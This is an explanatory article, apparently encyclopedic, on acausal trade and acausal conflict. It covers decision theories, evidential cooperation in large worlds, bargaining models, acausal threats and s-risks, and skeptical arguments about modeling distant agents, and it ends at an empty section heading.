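# Skeptical arguments that acausal trade and acausal conflict are infeasible or negligible

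## What acausal trade and acausal conflict are

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents that can neither affect nor communicate with each other. Each infers how the other behaves and, on that basis, does something the other would value. An agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a civilization, or a computer program. Acausal conflict covers the losses that arise when such agents threaten each other, commit to incompatible demands, or fail to agree on terms. Both ideas belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, though much of the discussion has taken place on internet forums rather than in journals.

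In an acausal trade, each party changes its own part of the world to suit the other's values. Unlike in an ordinary trade, nothing passes between them, and neither ever sees what it has gained. Such a deal can only attract agents who care what happens in places they will never reach. For example, someone who wants there to be less suffering or more art anywhere can gain from a distant stranger's choices, unlike someone who cares only about her own experiences.

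### Causal separation

Nothing moves faster than light, so an agent can affect only a limited region of space and time, called its future light cone. Because space is expanding, sufficiently distant regions recede so fast that light leaving Earth today will never reach them. The cosmic event horizon is the limit beyond which a signal sent now can never reach an observer. It differs from the edge of the observable universe, about 46.5 billion light-years away, which is the current distance to the farthest sources whose light has already reached us. Two civilizations beyond each other's event horizons can no longer affect each other.

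Other kinds of separation depend on more speculative physics. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps dividing into branches that no longer influence one another. In the theory of eternal inflation, there are many universes, some with different physical constants. In discussions of acausal trade, a "large world" is any universe or multiverse with very many civilizations (perhaps infinitely many) out of one another's reach.

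Never interacting is a stricter condition than being unable to communicate before choosing. In a short post titled *Acausal Trade*, Stuart Armstrong compares a copy of oneself in the next room with a copy in the next universe. One cannot consult either copy before choosing, but one will meet the copy in the next room afterwards. Armstrong reserves "fully" acausal trade for cases where the two never meet.

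Agents with no contact may still reach the same conclusion through the same reasoning. Pupils in two schools who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 because they are doing the same calculation. Douglas Hofstadter made this comparison in 1983, arguing that rational people facing the same problem will likewise reason their way to the same conclusion. He called cooperation on this basis "superrationality".

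### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard illustration is a game between an agent and her twin, an exact copy of her. Each must decide whether to help the other, without contact between them. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 10. The table lists the agent's payoff first and the twin's second.

| | Twin helps | Twin does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent helps** | 9, 9 | −1, 10 |
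| **Agent does not help** | 10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the twin does, the agent is better off by 1 if she does not help. But if both follow that argument, each gets 0 when they could each have had 9. Because the twin is an exact copy in an identical situation, the twin will do whatever she does. Only two of the four cells in the table can therefore occur, the one where each gets 9 and the one where each gets 0.

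Real partners would be less alike, so the argument needs a version with probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent helps, given that the first one does, and let *q* be the probability that the other agent helps, given that the first one does not. Helping then has an expected value of 10*p* − 1, and not helping has an expected value of 10*q*. Helping comes out ahead when

10(*p* − *q*) > 1.

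The correlation that matters here is *p* − *q*, the amount by which learning one's own choice changes the probability of the other agent's choice. Helping is worthwhile if the benefit of being helped, multiplied by this correlation, exceeds the loss from helping. With these numbers, the correlation must be above 0.1.

Whether helping is worthwhile depends on how strongly the two agents' choices are correlated, not on how likely the other agent is to help. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.90, the other agent is very likely to help either way, so helping is worth 8.5 and not helping is worth 9. If *p* is 0.15 and *q* is 0.03, the other agent probably won't help either way, but helping is worth 0.5 and not helping is worth 0.3.

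Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which applied superrationality to a large world, treats this correlation as a matter of what one agent should believe about another, not as a frequency in past behavior. Oesterheld points out that if two agents made the same choice every time, the record would show no statistical correlation, because neither choice ever varied. Yet an observer who did not already know that choice would learn a lot about one agent from seeing the other.

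The number of partners also affects whether cooperation is worthwhile. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people each choose between adding $2 to every other player's payoff and taking $5 for themselves. With only one other player, the generous choice would bring in at most $2 and give up $5, so even a perfect correlation would not make it worthwhile. With nineteen others, the possible gain is $38, so a correlation of about 0.13 with each is enough.

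That calculation omits a loss that becomes important in a large world. Among the many agents whose choices resemble one's own, some will share one's values, and if they also help strangers, they give up resources that would have served those values. Whether the gains from helping outweigh the losses then depends on how strongly one's choice is correlated with the choices of agents who have different values, relative to the choices of agents who have the same values.

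### What the decision theories recommend

Whether *p* − *q* should enter the calculation in the first place is a matter of dispute. Four positions recur.

- **Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that one should choose by what one's act would cause. Since helping has no effect on the twin, it causes only the loss of 1, and a follower of CDT does not help. Her twin reasons the same way, and both end with 0.
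- **Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, given that one performs it. The agent expects 9 if she helps and 0 if she does not, so she helps. She would also help a less similar partner, as long as the correlation stayed above 0.1.
- **Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. The twin runs the same procedure, so the agent in effect picks between 9 for both and 0 for both, and she helps. Correlations with some other origin than a shared procedure give her no such reason.
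- **Updatelessness** means acting on the policy that looked best before one's observations came in, and it can be combined with EDT. In the plain twin case the combination changes nothing: the agent helps. It makes a difference if a reliable informant first tells each twin what the other will do, because an ordinary follower of EDT then stops helping (her own choice no longer tells her anything new), while an updateless agent keeps to the policy of helping whatever the news.

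### Two routes to a deal

Theorists use twins as a convenient example. Distant agents who are not copies of each other would need some other link between their decisions, and the literature describes two.

In reciprocal modeling, each agent predicts or simulates the other and helps only if the other would help in return. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the wiki of the internet forum LessWrong, gives a toy example in which one agent values time above all and the other values space. If the agent that values time is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, it can do little for its own goal but a lot for the other's. It may therefore work for the other's goal, provided it predicts that the other agent, in a universe with plenty of time, would do the same in return. The agents need not resemble each other, but each must be good at prediction and have grounds for thinking that an agent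 like the other exists.

The difficulty is that each agent's decision depends on a prediction of the other's, which creates a loop. Oesterheld notes that work on programs with access to each other's source code has shown that they can sometimes resolve this loop and cooperate. Outside that setting, predictions can be more or less accurate. A comment under Paul Christiano's post *Three reasons to cooperate* suggests measuring their accuracy by comparing the probability the other agent assigns to one's helping when one does help and when one does not. If the difference is 0.3, and the other agent's own chance of helping rises by half as much as its estimate, the resulting correlation is 0.15. This is above the 0.1 needed for a deal in which each agent loses 1 by helping and gains 10 if helped.

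Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires no simulation. An agent helps satisfy other agents' values because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will choose likewise. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it further and gain 1 unit by her own values, or build a flourishing society that would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Far away, an art lover lives in a world already full of art but also full of misery, which she could easily relieve. If the two think alike about such situations, the first one's decision to build the flourishing society is evidence that the second will relieve the misery. Neither has to identify the other. An agent can even have reason to help those who cannot return the help, as long as its choice is also evidence about agents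 who can.

Writers use the term "acausal trade" differently. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL), a list of objections and replies by Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, reserves it for deals of the form "I do this for you if you do that for me" and holds that ECL is typically something else. Oesterheld allows that cooperation through similarity may be a special case of acausal trade. The distinction is also less clear than the two examples suggest. One reader objected to Nguyen and Aldred that an agent who relies on a correlation has to make sure it survives her own reasoning about it, and that this check may closely resemble mutual prediction.

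However, an objection to one route may not apply to the other. If no civilization could compute what a particular stranger in another universe would do, reciprocal modeling would be impossible, but ECL might still work because it doesn't require that computation. If agents with different values reasoned so differently that one's choice was no evidence about the other's, ECL would give them no reason to cooperate, but a sufficiently good predictor could still make a deal with an agent quite unlike itself. Detailed knowledge of other agents helps with reciprocal modeling, where a modeler wants to know as much as possible about her partner's policy, but it can undermine ECL. An agent who already knows what the others will decide learns nothing further from her own decision, so she loses her reason to help unless she is updateless.

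### Threats and s-risks

An acausal threat is a policy of harming what another agent values unless that agent complies, where the two agents have no causal contact and the threat can work only if the target predicts it. Suppose one civilization wants a certain kind of monument built in as many places as possible, and another, in a different universe, cares about suffering wherever it occurs. The first could adopt a policy of creating suffering in its own universe unless the second builds monuments. It can't communicate this demand, so the second has a reason to comply only if it predicts the policy, and the first has a reason to adopt the policy only if it expects the second to predict it and give in.

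Conflict can also arise without threats. Two agents who would both gain from a deal may each settle in advance on terms the other will not accept, and because they cannot communicate, neither finds out in time to adjust.

Such possibilities are worth taking seriously because of how much harm powerful agents might do. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far. An outcome can qualify even if most of the population is not suffering, because in a civilization spread over many galaxies, the suffering of a small fraction could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Acausal conflict would be one way to reach such an outcome if agents carried out threats of that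 size. If a threat succeeds, the harm comes instead from what the victim gives up.

### Three kinds of skepticism

People who dismiss acausal trade and acausal conflict often run together three claims, which need different arguments.

The most sweeping skeptical claim is that acausal dealings are incoherent, meaning that it makes no sense for an agent to have a reason to take part in them. A committed follower of CDT may say this because she thinks correlations without causal influence give no reason to act. Someone may also say it because they think the benefits and correlations have no defined values in an infinite world, and so cannot be multiplied.

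A more modest skeptic accepts the reasoning but argues that acausal dealings are infeasible. On this view, the twins in the example should perhaps help each other, but actual civilizations are not twins, cannot predict one another well enough, and make decisions that are not correlated enough to meet whatever threshold applies. This is a claim about the world and the limits of computation. A proof that two programs can cooperate by reading each other's code does not refute it, because nobody has the source code of an alien civilization.

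The third claim is that acausal dealings are feasible but too small to matter. In a few cases, benefit times correlation might exceed what an agent gives up, but the total gain might still be small compared with what she can achieve by ordinary causal means. Or the calculation might recommend only what she already had reason to do. This claim would be enough to justify ignoring acausal dealings in practice. It is also the hardest of the three to infer from what people do. For instance, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on ECL lists work up to 2025 and states that the topic is not currently among the organization's priorities. The organization could have made that decision while accepting any of the three claims or none of them.

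A skeptic can object to different parts of the idea for different reasons. She might consider reciprocal modeling infeasible and ECL merely unimportant, or think that trade could work between very capable agents but threats could not. The stakes also matter. A one-in-a-thousand chance that acausal conflict is possible would give little reason to expect it, but could still be too high to ignore if the harm were an s-risk.

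## The case that dealings with distant agents are possible and important

The most detailed case is for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which doesn't require anyone to simulate an alien mind. Writers usually discuss trade through mutual simulation only for superintelligent AI systems, whereas Oesterheld thinks that humans could start cooperating now, based on their similarity to distant agents.

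1. The world is large enough to hold a vast number of agents whom humans can never affect.
2. Some of them think about situations like this one much as some humans do, but have different values.
3. Agents can often do a lot for other values at little cost to their own, so all of them would gain if all of them did so.
4. A person's decision to help is evidence that similar agents decide to help too. She therefore has reason to serve a compromise between the values of all the cooperators, and not just her own.

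Step 4 needs a decision theory, such as EDT, that counts this kind of evidence as a reason to act.

### The grounds for a large world

The least exotic reason to think distant agents exist is that space may be infinite. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 described the spatially infinite universe as the simplest and most popular model at the time. Measurements by the Planck satellite put the curvature of space very close to zero. In the standard models, space is infinite if its curvature is zero or negative, and finite if it is even slightly positive. The measurements can't distinguish these cases, but even a finite universe would probably be at least 250 times as large as the part visible from Earth.

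The argument depends a good deal on whether the universe is infinite. An infinite universe with similar contents throughout would contain infinitely many civilizations, however rare intelligent life is. A universe 250 times the size of the observable part would contain many only if intelligent life is fairly common, and nobody has yet found any beyond Earth.

Eternal inflation, the many-worlds interpretation and a cyclic universe would each supply more agents. A cyclic universe expands and collapses repeatedly, and could produce new civilizations each time. Physicists disagree about all three ideas. Oesterheld cites informal polls in which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted many-worlds. The many-worlds branches most like ours are also less useful for trade, because they split off recently and the people in them have mostly the same values as people here.

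Oesterheld also argues on prudential grounds that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the world is large should mostly act as if it is. Her choice is evidence about far more agents in a large world than in a small one, so more is at stake there. The argument doesn't work for a person who wants to raise average welfare, because she has the most influence in a small world, where she and her neighbors make up more of the population.

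The claim that the world is large is probably the firmest premise in the argument. If the world is infinite, though, the sums that the argument relies on may be undefined. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem and expects its solution to preserve most conclusions drawn from the finite case.

### Similar reasoners with different values

The second premise requires agents who reason alike but have different values. If everyone who reasoned well ended up with the same values, they would already be working toward the same goals and would have little to trade.

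Oesterheld replies that a decision theory determines how an agent pursues its goals, whatever those goals are. He imagines twenty pure sadists playing the donation game described earlier, with hours of torturing a victim as the prize instead of money. If they think alike, each has reason to cooperate, and the result is more torture. He also points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, two writers who take non-causal reasoning seriously, have quite different values. However, two people from the same intellectual circle are weak evidence about agents across a universe. Critics such as DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also suspect that agents correlate much more with those who share their values.

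Even on Oesterheld's view, the group of relevant agents is much smaller than the group of similar ones. If someone does a thing only for a certain reason, her choice is no evidence about agents who have never considered that reason or don't care about it. A person who helps distant strangers because of ECL therefore gets evidence only about agents who also take such arguments seriously. She loses nothing by leaving everyone else out of the deal, because every cooperator knows that she won't be excluded herself.

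Narrower exclusions backfire. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has a reason to adopt that policy. Dennis's reasoning instead suggests that another player, Dana, is making an exception for Dana.

Cooperators must care about what happens in distant places and have values that other agents can discover and help fulfill. A stranger cannot further the values of someone whose morality consists entirely of rules for her own conduct. Oesterheld cites a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers described themselves as consequentialists (people who judge acts by their outcomes), but he thinks nearly everyone cares about outcomes to some extent.

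### How tiny influences might add up

Most agents in a large world will resemble a given person very little, and Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of them have no correlation with her on the decision to cooperate. If a billion agents remain, and her cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can still expect 10 million more cooperators.

A person may have almost no influence over any particular distant agent and yet be nearly certain of having some influence overall. Oesterheld compares this to a box of 1,000,000 balls, each with an independent 1/1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains about 1,000 blue balls. He uses the comparison to answer the objection that the argument looks like a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs every ordinary consideration.

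The comparison depends on the chances being roughly independent. Suppose there is instead a 1/1,000 chance that every ball is blue, and otherwise none are. Each ball still has a 1/1,000 chance of being blue, and the expected number of blue balls is still 1,000. But now there is a 99.9% chance that the box contains no blue balls, and adding more balls doesn't lower that chance.

ECL probably involves both kinds of uncertainty. The moods and upbringings of individual aliens may vary independently, but three questions have the same answer for everyone: whether the world is large, whether correlations are reasons to act, and whether minds with different values correlate at all. Someone who sees a 10% chance that all three answers are the ones Oesterheld needs has a 10% chance of the benefit, however many aliens there are. A 10% chance is hardly a Pascal's mugging, but someone who puts the chance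 at one in a billion can't use the example of the box of balls to raise it.

Influences also add up only if they point mostly in one direction. Some distant agents may be *less* likely to cooperate if she does, but Oesterheld thinks such agents would be rare, since evolution is unlikely to produce minds that work out what similar minds would do and then do the opposite. There is also a mathematical limit on such opposition. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing, so three agents can't all be opposites of one another. More generally, if each of *n* agents either cooperates (1) or doesn't (0), the covariances between an average agent's choice and all the others' cannot sum to less than −1/4, but they can sum to as much as (*n* − 1)/4. This limits the possible harm for an average agent but doesn't show that the sum is positive.

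### What a compromise would ask for

Oesterheld gives a simple calculation of how much the cooperators should do for one another. Suppose that *n* agents have unrelated goals and always make the same choice. Each can produce *b* units of value for herself, or *c* units for each of *k* agents chosen at random from the group. If everyone helps, any one helper has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting her. There are *n* helpers, so she expects

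*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc*.

Helping is better for her when *kc* is greater than *b*. If each agent can help only one other, she should give her own values no priority and help whenever she can do more for a stranger's values than for her own. Oesterheld calls the perfect symmetry unrealistic and offers the calculation only as an illustration. With weaker correlations, the benefit has to exceed the sacrifice by a wider margin, as in the twin example.

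Real cooperators would differ in their resources and opportunities, so they would need a rule for how much each value system counts. Oesterheld starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the compromise never ranks one prospect below another when every party likes the first at least as much. Then it must amount to maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, which represent their preferences as numbers.

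The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights mean nothing until everyone's utilities are on comparable scales, because multiplying someone's utilities by 100 changes none of her choices but makes her count 100 times as much in the sum. Setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 would make the scales comparable, but then a millionaire might have to spend half her fortune on a beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would be better off staying out. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

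The right weights can also depend on when the agents settle them. In one of his examples, two agents are about to receive control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other the reverse. Each can then take one portion of cake for herself or send 1.2 portions to the other. Before they know the flavor, both do best by agreeing that whoever prefers it gets all the cake. If the flavors are equally likely, each then expects 2.2 units of value, compared with 1.5 if both take their own portions. But if the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing under the agreement, when she could have had a portion worth 1, so she will keep to it only if she is updateless.

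To work out what people should do differently, Finnveden starts in *Implications of ECL* from the principle that ECL favors benefiting the values of people whose decisions might correlate with one's own. Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation and moral pluralism, and putting less effort into campaigns for contested values, since one's opponents elsewhere will be campaigning too. He also judges, without calculating the likely gains, that ensuring future AI systems reason well about decision theory could be among the most effective projects altruists have considered.

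### Treutlein's bargaining model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the search for a compromise as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows exactly who the other parties are. Each agent knows its own type, meaning its values and situation, and has beliefs about how common the other types are. An agent's payoff is the sum of what everyone contributes to its values. This assumption suits someone who cares about total welfare across the multiverse, but not someone who cares about the average.

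With *n* agents, the expected utility of an agent of type *t* is

what she does for her own values + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*s* | *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*).

The sum runs over all types *s*, including her own. *p*(*s* | *t*) is the probability she gives to any other agent being of type *s*, and *u*(*s*, *t*) is what an agent of type *s* does for her values. When *n* is very large, the first term hardly matters, so almost everything she cares about depends on what other agents do.

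With only two types, the condition for a worthwhile deal becomes simple. Let *r* be the probability that another agent is of the other type. Let *G* be what her values gain when an agent of that type joins the compromise, and *L* what they lose when an agent of her own type does. She gains if

*rG* > (1 − *r*)*L*.

If *r* is 1/2, *G* only has to be greater than *L*, but if *r* is 1/100, *G* has to be more than 99 times *L*. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a larger universe makes a worthwhile deal more valuable but can't make a bad one worthwhile. Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can account for doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate.

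He also shows why the cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum if they want a Pareto optimal outcome, one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose two agents in different universes both produce art and relieve suffering. The first counts a unit of art as worth two units of relief, and has adjusted her efforts until she could get one more unit of art only by giving up two of relief. The second counts a unit of relief as worth two of art, and has adjusted hers accordingly. If the first makes one unit less art, she can provide two more units of relief. If the second provides one unit less relief, she can make two more units of art. In total, there is one more unit of each. Gains like this are available until both agents use the same exchange rate.

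Treutlein considers the Nash bargaining solution as a way to choose the exchange rate. In its basic form, this is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Unlike some ways of putting utilities on a common scale, it leaves no party worse off than it would be without a compromise. Treutlein suggests that it could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate might all choose because it stands out.

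Whether rational agents would carry out such a deal depends on what they believe about each other. In an ordinary game-theoretic equilibrium, each player takes the others' choices as fixed, which rules out helping in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a "dependency equilibrium", a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each player's action has the highest expected utility given that she takes it. Suppose the twins are nearly certain that both will help, and put the remaining probability on both refusing. Each twin then expects 9 if she helps and 0 if she refuses, so this belief is a dependency equilibrium in which they cooperate.

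Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies when gains are measured from an ordinary equilibrium, but so do many other outcomes. In the twin case, the belief that both will independently refuse is also a dependency equilibrium. The result shows that cooperation can be rational for agents who already believe that their choices are linked in the right way, but it doesn't give agents a reason to adopt that belief.

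### How quickly the gains shrink

In Treutlein's toy examples, two types of agent have equal resources, and each can invest in its own values or the other's. Returns diminish, so the first resources spent on a neglected goal achieve the most. If returns grow with the square root of resources, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of *r* as agents become less confident that partners exist. A partner who seems less likely to exist is worth less, and the agents therefore also do less for each other. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term from Stuart Armstrong. With logarithmic returns, which diminish much faster as resources are added, the gains fall more slowly.

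The table illustrates the difference with a small calculation. Each agent has one unit of resources and invests a share *x* of it in a given goal. The return is either √*x* or ln(1 + 1000*x*), which stands for logarithmic returns. Both types choose the division that is best for them jointly.

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Share given to the other type (square root) | Gain over no trade (square root) | Share given to the other type (logarithmic) | Gain over no trade (logarithmic) |
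|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 22% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 5.9% |

Someone who thinks that only a tenth of the relevant agents have the other set of values has little reason to act on ECL in the square-root case, but she should still give away a tenth of her resources in the logarithmic case. Nobody knows which curve better describes the values of distant civilizations.

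Treutlein concedes two further problems. The Nash bargaining solution can be unstable, because some cooperators may do better by leaving and making a smaller deal among themselves. He proves that a stable compromise always exists in his additive model if the remaining agents respond in the way that is worst for those who leave, choosing only among options that are Pareto optimal for themselves. If the remaining agents go back to an ordinary equilibrium instead, there may be no stable compromise. Two agents can also sometimes help each other in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

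The other problem is that a bargaining solution needs a default, the outcome if talks fail, and ECL involves no talks. The default might be that everyone pursues her own values, or it might be whatever each party would choose to strengthen her bargaining position. Under the second option, threats affect the terms of the deal even though nobody has made one, and Treutlein shows that this can leave an agent worse off than an ordinary equilibrium would.

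### Goods that many value systems share

In Treutlein's examples, agents gain by serving values they don't hold. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-run future, considers goods that nearly everyone values a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else cares about, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of her simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of civilizations, so acting alone, she makes simulations. But if everyone switches, each person gets a million galaxies of civilizations instead of one galaxy of simulations, which makes her 1,000 times better off.

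The usual obstacle is free-riding, because each person would do best if everyone else switched and she didn't. Governments deal with this through taxes. For followers of EDT, ECL might deal with it without enforcement, because an agent who keeps her resources for herself gets evidence that the agents correlated with her do the same. ECL would also work for a dictator who controls everything on Earth and has nobody nearby to trade with.

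How much an agent gains by switching depends on the number of correlated agents who share her widely held values divided by the number who share her private ones. In the example, switching is worthwhile if this ratio is above 1,000. Forethought suggests that it could be so large that more than $10^30 goes to the shared good for every dollar an agent gives up, because the space of possible minds is vast and few of those minds would share any one person's private tastes.

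That figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured either number in the ratio. It also ignores differences in the strength of correlation. If agents who share her private tastes are a million times as strongly correlated with her as the rest, the ratio falls by a factor of a million. Forethought says its authors disagree about how closely values and ways of making decisions are correlated, and therefore about the size of the multiplier.

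The example further assumes that people value both kinds of goods linearly, so that twice as much is always twice as good. If people devote a fixed share of their resources to each kind of good whatever it costs, as much human behavior today suggests, they wouldn't spend more on shared goods when those became cheaper. The goods that distant agents agree on also might not be worth having. Forethought mentions sadism and nothingness as goals they could conceivably converge on.

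## The objection that distant agents cannot be modeled well enough

Reciprocal modeling demands more of an agent than ECL does. A civilization that wants to trade this way must work out which distant agents exist, what they want and whether they would reciprocate, without receiving a signal from any of them. The wiki entry *Acausal Trade* contrasts this with an earlier idea of Gary Drescher's, in which each agent guesses the other's behavior from its own because the two are identical or similar. Traders can't count on such a resemblance, and can only estimate the probability that agents with certain goals and habits exist.

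Distant agents have little evidence to use in modeling each other. As Armstrong stresses, they know nothing about each other individually. They may have a statistical picture of the early universe, some idea of how often life evolves, and the results of any simulations they have run.

### The number of possible agents

Skeptics on LessWrong often begin by arguing that there are too many possible agents to model. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and about 4 × 10^32 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second) have passed since the Big Bang, which gives about 4 × 10^112 atom-femtoseconds. There are more possible 375-bit computer programs than that. 375 bits is only about 47 characters of text, and a description of a mind and its goals would presumably be far longer. A civilization that used one atom for one femtosecond to model a particular agent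 would therefore give that agent much more than an equal share of the available atom-femtoseconds.

The civilization could instead ask what possible agents want on average. Skeptics respond with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence. If that is right, for every agent that would trade to have an apple in a certain place, another would trade to keep apples away from it, and the average demand is close to zero. Philosophers similarly object to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods, who would reward incompatible kinds of worship.

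If orthogonality fails completely, all advanced agents want the same things and have nothing to trade. That leaves an intermediate case, with perhaps between 10 and 10^30 plausible sets of goals. The skeptic considers this range suspiciously narrow compared with the number of conceivable goals. Even within this range, trade requires each side to expect that the other exists and takes it seriously, and to prefer what it gets in the other's universe to what it could have made in its own.

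The obvious reply is that possible agents should be weighted by probability, not just counted. Suppose half of all civilizations belong to 20 common types, and the other half are scattered over 10^300 rare ones. A modeler who studied only the 20 common types would cover half of her potential partners. The number of possible agents does make it hopeless to model them all, which few defenders dispute. But to show that modeling is hopeless in general, a skeptic also has to argue that the probability is spread thinly over many types.

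The claim that demands cancel out is even weaker. In his 2017 series of posts *Acausal Trade*, Armstrong distinguishes goals that compete from goals that are opposed. An agent who wants green objects and one who wants blue objects compete for the same materials, but only an agent who wants *fewer* green objects is opposed to the first agent. Most pairs of goals picked at random would merely compete, so averaging over them yields an enormous number of small claims rather than zero.

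That still helps the skeptic, because a civilization with 10^80 atoms can't give even one atom to each of 10^300 equally deserving claimants. The defender needs many of them to be satisfied by the same goods. One suggestion is that an agent might most want an intricate molecular shape that nobody else could guess, but consider a large supply of granite spheres good enough. If many agents have unusual first choices but overlapping second choices, a trader can provide the second choices they share.

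Acausal trade requires each partner to single out the other. This complicates another defense, that a civilization need only find a suitable partner rather than trade with the whole multiverse. *Acausal Trade* describes an agent who correctly identifies the type she could best trade with, but then realizes that agents of that type will think her type is rare. They have little reason to model her, so her search has gained her almost nothing. Unlimited computing power on both sides would remove the problem, as would a way to prove general facts about other universes without simulating them.

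### Armstrong's rooms

Armstrong's series contains a simple model of how uncertainty about partners affects trade. There are *N* rooms, and room *i* contains an agent with probability *pᵢ*. Each agent has her own utility function and can act only inside her room. The agents never meet, may not know how many rooms there are, and may be unsure of one another's goals. Each can give up some of her own utility to raise another's. Armstrong assumes that *N* is finite, that the agents' utilities are on comparable scales, and that a fair deal benefits both sides equally.

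In his worked example, each of two agents can raise the other's utility at a steadily growing loss to herself. Once she has raised it by *x*, raising it slightly further lowers her own utility by *x* per unit, so raising it by *x* in total lowers her own by *x*²/2. If it is certain that both agents exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1, which lowers her own by 1/2 and leaves each 1/2 better off overall.

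Now let *q* be the probability that the other agent exists. Each agent should stop helping when the next unit would cost more than *q*, since that is the chance of there being anyone to return it. She gives *q*, pays *q*²/2, and has a chance *q* of receiving *q* herself. Her expected gain is

*q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists | Help each gives | Cost of helping | Expected help received | Expected net gain |
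|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When the probability falls to a tenth, the gain falls to a hundredth. Treutlein found the same "double decrease" with square-root returns. It also occurs if partners certainly exist but may have the wrong goals or refuse to trade.

A large number of possible partners can make up for this. With *n* of them the gain is *nq*²/2, assuming that helping several at once takes no fewer resources than helping each separately. A hundred possible partners, each with a 10% chance of existing, are worth as much as one certain partner. The gain grows faster than the number of partners if some goals can be served together. Armstrong's example is making green staples for one agent who likes staples and another who likes green things.

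However, the effect of extra candidates depends on whether they add real partners or only add uncertainty about who the real partners are. Suppose an agent expects 100 real partners. If she knows exactly who they are, *n* is 100, *q* is 1, and she gains 50. If they could be any of a million equally likely candidates, *q* is 0.0001 and she gains 0.005. She expects the same number of real partners in both cases but gains 10,000 times less in the second, even before subtracting the resources she uses for modeling. If the world is so large that every candidate exists somewhere, she would instead have to estimate how common each type is, which may be undefined in an infinite world without a rule for weighting agents.

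Armstrong writes that he expected to find subtle theoretical problems but found mostly practical ones. He leaves aside two theoretical questions: how to handle infinitely many agents, and whether agents should honor deals they would have made before they existed. Honoring such deals would lead everyone to maximize a single joint utility function, but he doubts that anyone would accept one, since it gives an agent nothing at the moment she accepts it.

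One practical obstacle is that agents may have incompatible ideas of fairness. Agents with the broadest ideas of fairness can join the largest trading networks, but they probably gain less from each partner. Some goals are also nearly useless for trade. *Acausal Trade* gives the example of an agent who wants a network in which every node knows the name of every other node. This goal is easy to describe, but a distant stranger can't add to the network, because new nodes elsewhere would never learn the existing names. An agent who wants a high average is almost as hard to trade with, because additional copies of what she likes can lower that average.

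Some agents may not want to trade at all. Armstrong describes a way to build an AI that doesn't. Its builders switch it on only if some random event occurs, and reward it only for the difference that being switched on makes. Distant agents can't observe the event, so they'd make the same offer either way, and the AI gets no reward for what they provide. Every agent built like this also makes trade less attractive to the others. But an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation could still have reason to please the simulator, who can observe the event.

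Other skeptics point out that natural selection in one universe doesn't favor an organism for benefits it produces in another. Civilizations that spend resources on agents in other universes might lose ground to neighbors who don't. Defenders reply that a civilization able to rearrange stars would probably control its own development and face little such selection. Neither side has a model of how common traders would be. One commenter proposed building such a model by considering all the programs in some simple language, without first picking out those inclined to cooperate. Genuine traders might be vastly outnumbered by programs that mistakenly send benefits to partners who don't exist.

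Armstrong nevertheless thinks a lot of trade might take place, because the number of potential agents could be absurdly high. A higher number would raise the gains from trade if it came from more civilizations of a familiar type, but would lower them if it came from more guesses about the same civilizations.

### Why the prediction has to depend on the choice

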